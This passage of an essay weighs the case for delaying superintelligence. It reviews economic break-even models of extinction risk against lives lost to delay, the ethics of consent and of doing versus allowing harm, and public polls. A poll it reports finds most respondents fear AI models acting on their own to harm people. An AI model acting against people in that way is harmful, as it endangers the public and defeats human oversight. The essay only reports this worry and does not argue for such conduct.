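An Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends his model to pauses. In August 2025, its author reported a coding error. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that far less risk is acceptable. They assume AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. At a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. (They write 0.0028% in the text, apparently because they misread the 0.0028 in their table as a percentage.) At a curvature of 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

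This 0.28% limit is far below the 4.9% that Jones finds at the same curvature, so curvature can't explain the difference. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean someone could live on about a dollar a year. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If we value a year of life at six years' consumption and keep their other assumptions, the limit rises to about 16%. Their conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends on an implausibly high value of life.

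### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that advanced AI will arrive anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

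Such spending is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer. In his main case, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If they count as much as one extra generation the size of today's population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

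| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones thinks the right amount is far above current spending. He seems likely to be right about that even if his main case is too optimistic. But nobody knows how much spending reduces the risk, and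 Jones chose the range for that input.

### Paying in delay instead of money

A high value of life is a good reason to spend money on safety, but it has no bearing on whether to delay AI. Suppose a one-year delay leads to 30 million deaths, or 0.37% of everyone alive. At $10 million a life, that loss is worth $37,000 per person, which equals the value of lowering extinction risk by 0.37 percentage points. The value of life cancels out, so the break-even is the same as before. Where spending on safety works, it has an advantage over delay because it reduces people's consumption somewhat but doesn't make them wait for cures.

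A delay also postpones growth. Jones doesn't calculate the loss from a one-year delay, but we can calculate it using his model with a one-off risk. The table shows how far extinction risk would have to fall to offset that loss if the risk is small to begin with. At higher risks, a smaller fall is enough.

| Curvature | AI only raises growth to 10% | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
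| 2 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, most of the harm from delay comes from deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI made people much richer but took decades to lower death rates, a fall in extinction risk of 0.2 percentage points would justify a year's delay in this model.

### The danger of waiting

Damon Binder's model counts only humanity's survival, not income or individual deaths. In each year of waiting there is a chance b that something else causes extinction, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, which superintelligence could have prevented. As in Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence has a one-off risk p, which safety work lowers at a yearly rate r. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so we multiply the two chances. The product is highest when

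p = b / (b + r)

This gives Binder's launch threshold of about 1%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it takes 29 years to reach that threshold, compared with a wait of eight months in Bostrom's model.

In Binder's model, even a very risky launch of superintelligence is better than never launching it if the danger from other causes always stays above some minimum greater than zero, because humanity would then eventually die out without it.

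He also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than humanity's. If it thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would launch at a risk of almost 9%. Sharing a safety technique with such a government could then increase the danger, by making a launch safe enough that the government would go ahead when humanity would still do better to wait.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a similar comparison using rough guesses. He puts the risk from launching superintelligence in 2022 at 50% and guesses that each year of safety research would lower it by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only 0.0001 points a year, so only dangers that people create could make waiting a mistake. If his guess about safety research is right, a year's delay would also be good for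 people alive today, since a 0.77-point fall in risk would be enough to make it worthwhile for them.

### Could faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress could lower the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose each level of technology has its own yearly chance of catastrophe, which is high when people can make deadly viruses and lower once they can detect and stop them. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level and faces half the total risk. If technology stopped advancing, people would live with today's dangers until one of them caused a catastrophe.

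Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. When they are poor, they accept new dangers in return for higher incomes. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they spend more on protection. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving in the long run only if curvature is above 1.

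In their own example, the danger today is about 0.1% a year, and jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival modestly, from about 65% to just under 66%.

The argument also fits AI less well than technology in general. It concerns *state risk*, the danger of living with a technology that already exists. Launching superintelligence is closer to a *transition risk*, the danger of introducing something new. Introducing technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk if each has a fixed risk, but it can raise the total if several risky experiments are more dangerous together than one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that all technology speeds up together. If only AI slowed down, people could keep improving vaccines and pandemic detection, though perhaps without the best AI to help them.

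In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), this rate can have an upper limit when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous.

Critics raised two objections to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model. Carl Shulman objected that it treats safety policy as a single decision by all humanity, according to a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Rival companies and governments don't decide that way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could be safer if policy fails badly enough for long enough. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model tied risk to consumption when technology is the more likely source, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. The 2024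 version links risk directly to technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

### Health gains against engineered viruses

Clancy has better data on benefits than the other modellers, because he estimates them from the past effects of science on health and income. He weighs them against the danger that faster science will let people engineer deadly viruses sooner. Leaving aside the collapse or extinction of civilisation, he finds that faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the population each year, which today would be 12 million people. The forecast death rates he uses are well below that.

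Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated the risks. About half were specialists and half were *superforecasters*, people with a good record of predicting near-term events. The specialists' estimates imply an extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the specialists' estimates, one version of the model makes faster science undesirable for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Only someone who values the future enormously should object if the superforecasters' estimates are used instead.

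Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. His main assumption is that the danger from viruses begins with a sudden jump, which faster science makes happen sooner. He doesn't model the danger from AI itself, so we can't use his result to decide whether to delay AI, but it shows how much such a decision can depend on whose forecasts we trust.

### Which assumptions matter most

None of these papers gives a break-even for a one-year delay of AI, but their assumptions imply one. The table again assumes a small initial risk.

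| Model | Fall in extinction risk needed | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, faster growth only | 0.1–0.7 points | How fast extra income loses value |
| Jones, growth and half the mortality | 0.6–1.1 points | How much and how soon AI lowers death rates |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.01 points | The value of a year of life |
| Binder | 0.1 points | The danger from other causes while waiting |
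| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 0.1 points | Whether danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it |

The estimates differ about a hundredfold, but many disagreements about delay don't depend on which one is right. If a five-year pause would cut extinction risk from 20% to 10%, as the commenter who argued with Barnett hopes, the risk would fall by an average of two percentage points a year, enough to justify the delay in every row. If the same pause would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points in total, or 0.02 a year, the delay would be justified only in Growiec and Prettner's row. The choice of economic model matters mainly for people who expect a reduction between these two.

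## Who may take the risk on everyone's behalf, and who gains from speed?

Nobody has a clear right to take the risk on everyone's behalf, and most poll respondents want AI to develop more slowly. Speed is worth most to the old and the seriously ill, who may not live to see a later cure. The break-even calculations and economists' models mostly leave out who has the right to decide and who gains. They assume that one planner chooses for the whole world, when in practice a few companies and governments do. They also count a death from cancer the same as a death caused by AI, although most people think it matters whether someone is killed or not saved, and whether that person agreed to the risk.

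### Is delaying a cure like killing?

Most people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even if the result is the same. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot argued that rescuers driving to save five people from the tide may leave one person in danger elsewhere to die, but may not run over someone trapped on the road to reach the five. James Rachels had rejected the distinction in 1975, arguing that a man who watches his young cousin drown in the bath, hoping to inherit, is as bad as one who holds the child under.

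People who slow AI down seem to allow deaths rather than cause them, because the deaths are from diseases such as cancer or malaria. Andreessen ignores this difference when he talks of murder. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit critical of the race to superintelligence, describes a milder version of the charge, in which anyone who slows down an AI able to cure cancer is "essentially letting people die".

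Someone who stops others from helping is harder to classify. Jeff McMahan (1993) imagined a firefighter who sets up a net for a man jumping from a burning building and then runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy pulls the net away. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the man, although the man was already falling.

Barnett made a similar argument in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. He said that if someone prevented the development of a cancer cure and he then died of cancer, that person would have harmed him, even if they preferred to call it a lost benefit. A critic replied that you can sue the factory whose fumes gave you cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure or the agency that refused to fund the research. Barnett thought a government that blocks AI is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating.

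The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that his use of force explains why, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient without forcing anyone. The critic also argued that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but that patients have no right to discoveries the scientist hasn't made, unless public money has already paid for the work. The critic eventually conceded that people who die for lack of a cure are harmed, but blamed the disease rather than the regulator. Barnett answered that what matters is whether we should try to prevent the deaths, which doesn't depend on anyone being liable for them.

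Barnett is right that lawsuits are a poor test, since the law ignores many wrongs. But his example persuades largely because the surgeon is ready and the patient is on the table. A regulator who kept a finished drug from dying patients would be much like the gunman or the enemy with the net. A rule that slows the training of models affects people nobody can identify, who might have received drugs nobody has invented yet. The accusation therefore becomes more serious as the cure gets closer.

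The surgeon also endangers only his patient. If his operation had a one in ten chance of blowing up the hospital, the other patients could reasonably stop him. Barnett acknowledges that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

### Does the same distinction apply to building AI?

It applies more strongly to the companies that build AI. If a company's system killed everyone, the company would have caused those deaths, and its hope of curing cancer would not excuse it, just as the need to save five people from the sea would not excuse Foot's rescuers for killing someone. Unlike those rescuers, though, the company only risks killing people, and we allow rescuers to take some risks with other people's lives, as when an ambulance drives fast through a town.

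The calculation can include the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one by giving the two different weights. In the worked example, a year of delay has to lower extinction risk by 0.37 percentage points to break even. If a company counts a death it causes as ten times as bad as one it fails to prevent, a fall of 0.037 points would be enough. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose a better one. Some would reject any fixed factor.

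The distinction between causing harm and allowing it gives a government much less guidance than it gives a company, because people expect the state to protect them from each other. We would usually blame a minister who let a factory poison a river, even though the ministry had poisoned nobody. A government likewise has some duty to prevent both deaths from AI and deaths from delay. Taken alone, the distinction could even favour speed, because a government that banned training would be stopping others from helping, while one that did nothing would only be allowing companies to endanger people.

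### Who has agreed to the risk?

In Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, the patient can ask about the odds, consider what their remaining years are worth and refuse. Nobody can opt out of the risk when a company launches a superintelligence, because if the launch goes wrong, it also kills the people who objected.

Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and thinks this suggests a shockingly elitist mindset. He had already argued for informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks goes a bit too far. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

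Häggström also objects that Bostrom's model mostly counts people's well-being and not what they want. He guesses that most people, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to answer that people misjudge their own interests. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone in order to give people very long lives.

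Bostrom answered similar complaints from other readers. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still work out the odds to help the patient decide. In the same way, one can ask how a launch date would affect particular interests without settling who ought to choose it. He works out what follows from one moral view, which he doesn't endorse as the whole truth, and he recommends no policy. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and he sees the practical question as how people with some influence should try to nudge it.

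Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to this moral view a "deniability clause", because it lets him disown the conclusions if anyone is upset by them. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people may well quote his paper without its qualifications. The abstract makes this easy, because it opens with the claim that superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette and gives the moral view that the analysis assumes only afterwards. Still, Bostrom is entitled to estimate the odds, just as a doctor may estimate a patient's odds without having permission to operate. The objection about consent applies mainly to anyone who would act on his results.

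A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent. If 60% of the world's people agreed to the risk, about 3.3 billion would not have, and roughly a quarter of the world's people are under 15, too young to give informed consent. Societies let airlines fly over houses without the owners' consent because the danger is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from air travel. A similarly tiny risk from AI might need only ordinary laws, but a 10% chance of killing everyone is far larger.

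Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with a year to live could ask why a launch needs a majority's consent when a delay needs nobody's. Häggström could reply that a launch may kill people, while a delay only fails to save them. His demand for consent therefore depends partly on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and anyone who agrees with Rachels has less reason to accept that demand.

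### What would the public accept?

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly, but pollsters have mostly asked about speed or danger in general. We can't tell from the answers how much extinction risk people would accept to get cures a year sooner.

A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults in September 2026 covered hopes for medicine as well as fears. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and it isn't clear how the country could do that while slowing down.

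Other polls asked people to choose between caution and speed, but didn't present cures as a benefit of speed. The 2025 Axios Harris poll, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), offered a choice between getting AI right, even if that meant slower progress, and advancing rapidly despite mistakes. Some 77% preferred to get it right, as one would expect when the alternative included mistakes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who badly wanted a cure for Parkinson's disease but cared little about China had no obvious option to choose.

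A majority still favours caution when asked a simpler question that mentions neither mistakes nor China. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But people who answered "too fast" could have been worried about lost jobs as easily as extinction. The newspaper interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver who was most worried about self-driving trucks.

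Australians have also become more worried. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of respondents said AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits, and 34% said the reverse. In 2024, the figures were 52% and 45%.

The strictest public standard comes from another Australian survey, of 933 people. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. An extinction risk of one in 55 million a year would kill the same number on average. No one could show that superintelligence was that safe, so taken literally the standard would amount to a ban. But the respondents may well have been thinking of everyday products. People also accept far more danger from heart surgery than from a flight,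 because the heart condition would otherwise kill them, and Bostrom and his critics disagree about whether AI is more like the surgery or the flight. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, adds that nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust, so their caution seems to depend on how companies behave.

People can also say they expect a catastrophe and do little about it. In a summer 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The title goes too far, since someone can care a great deal about extinction and still worry more about the rent. But the gap makes it hard to treat poll answers as informed consent.

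Häggström's guess about 1,000-year lives remains untested, though many people do seem to want the sort of medicine that Bostrom imagines. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* reports that 61% of Americans would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could, and that 64% would prefer a shorter life without physical and mental decline to a longer one with frailty. These answers are consistent with Bostrom's assumption that people would live long lives in youthful health. However, stopping one's biological age in the survey carried no risk to other people's lives.

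### What the old and the sick stand to gain

Individual break-evens vary enormously around the average. Suppose AI would save everyone from disease and ageing as soon as it arrived, and each person cared only about their own survival. A year's wait would then be worthwhile for someone if it lowered extinction risk by more than their chance of dying that year. The required reduction is about 0.07 percentage points for a healthy 20-year-old, two for a 70-year-old and eight for an 86-year-old.

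A patient with an even chance of surviving the year would accept a much higher risk. Launching today with a 40% risk of extinction would give that patient a 60% chance of survival, compared with 50% if a perfectly safe launch came in a year's time. But the expected death toll from launching today would be 3.3 billion people, whereas a patient who takes a 40% risk in surgery endangers only himself.

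Bostrom also considers *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. He finds that it favours an earlier launch, because the people closest to death are the worst off in terms of the life they have left, and they lose most by waiting.

The weights can easily change the answer. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, ten are old and each have a 10% chance of dying each year, and 90 are young and each have a 0.1% chance. Waiting a year would lower extinction risk by 1.5 percentage points.

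| Weight of an old person's life | Loss from waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a young person's | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Twice a young person's | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| Half a young person's | 0.59 | 1.43 |

(Losses and gains are in young people's lives.)

Waiting is better if all lives count equally, but launching now is better if old people count double.

The last row reflects the opposing idea that the old have already had their share. The philosopher John Harris called this the *fair innings* argument in *The Value of Life* (1985) and suggested the traditional 70 years as a full life. On this view, dying at 30 is unjust in a way that dying at 85, though sad, is not. The economist Alan Williams later used the argument to say that health services should give more weight to people unlikely to reach a normal lifespan.

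Both sides can claim to favour the worst-off, because they measure disadvantage differently. An 85-year-old has little life left, but if we compare whole lives, a 20-year-old who dies in an AI catastrophe is far worse off. The strictest version of this whole-life view doesn't count deaths after 70 at all. Those make up roughly half of all deaths worldwide, and probably a larger share of the deaths AI could prevent, so excluding them would lower the break-even in the worked example from 0.37 points to 0.2 or less.

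The full-life view fits a hospital with one donor heart better than it fits a cure for ageing. The hospital can give the heart to one patient only by denying it to another, and 70 years is roughly what most people in rich countries can hope for. If the young were going to live for centuries, 70 years would no longer look like a fair share. But the view still has some force during the wait, because launching early risks young people's lives mostly for the sake of older people.

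The poor have reasons to favour both speed and caution. A child who dies of malaria at three is badly off by any measure, and if AI could prevent that death soon, both kinds of priority would favour speed. But about half the people in sub-Saharan Africa are under 20 and would lose most of a lifetime in a catastrophe. A poor country could also easily face the same risk as a rich one and get the cure 20 years later.

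### People who could benefit and still prefer caution

Some people with a strong personal interest in faster medicine still want AI to slow down. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic. She has a mutation that makes breast and ovarian cancer much more likely. By 40, women with the mutation have a one in four risk of breast cancer. Her mother, who also has it, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35 and had her ovaries removed a few weeks before writing the essay.

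She has also known Amodei since she was 20, when he was working on early tests for cancer and became her mentor. Even so, she hopes for delays, partly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI learns fastest in fields like chess, where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, but cancer researchers have limited data and can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists haven't yet made full use of the AI they already have.

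Her other reason is that institutions aren't ready. Anthropic feared that people would use its model Fable 5 to develop bioweapons, so when it released the model, it at first blocked most basic questions about biology. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Days later, the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down altogether. In this case, releasing a stronger model quickly did little for cancer patients, because nobody had worked out how to let biologists use it safely.

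If AI won't cure cancer soon, Pierson gives up little by waiting, so her choice is a weaker guide than her essay's title suggests for someone who does expect a cure. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result, so she and Barnett differ mainly over what AI will do. She can also accept a risk only for herself, and a woman with the same mutation who already has advanced breast cancer may reasonably choose differently.

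Other people accept that AI might save their families and still want to wait. One man wrote, after his mother died of bacterial meningitis, that it had been easy to call for more safety research until he learned how much even one more day mattered. He thought faster progress could have saved her, but was still terrified that it would kill everyone. A reader whose father has Parkinson's disease replied that he would not risk everyone's life to prevent his father's death, or his own. An ageing researcher in the same discussion thought nobody alive today would reach 200 without artificial general intelligence, but left it to others to decide whether that was worth the risk.

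These people were writing on a forum where fear of AI is common, so they aren't typical. Polls are a better guide to what older people want, and they don't show older people demanding speed. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 60% of people aged 60 or over said AI was developing too fast, compared with 70% of those under 30. That small gap is in the direction self-interest would predict. But in the Axios Harris poll, baby boomers were the most cautious generation, with 91% in favour of going slowly, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Perhaps older people care about their grandchildren, or perhaps, like Pierson, they don't expect the cures to come in time.
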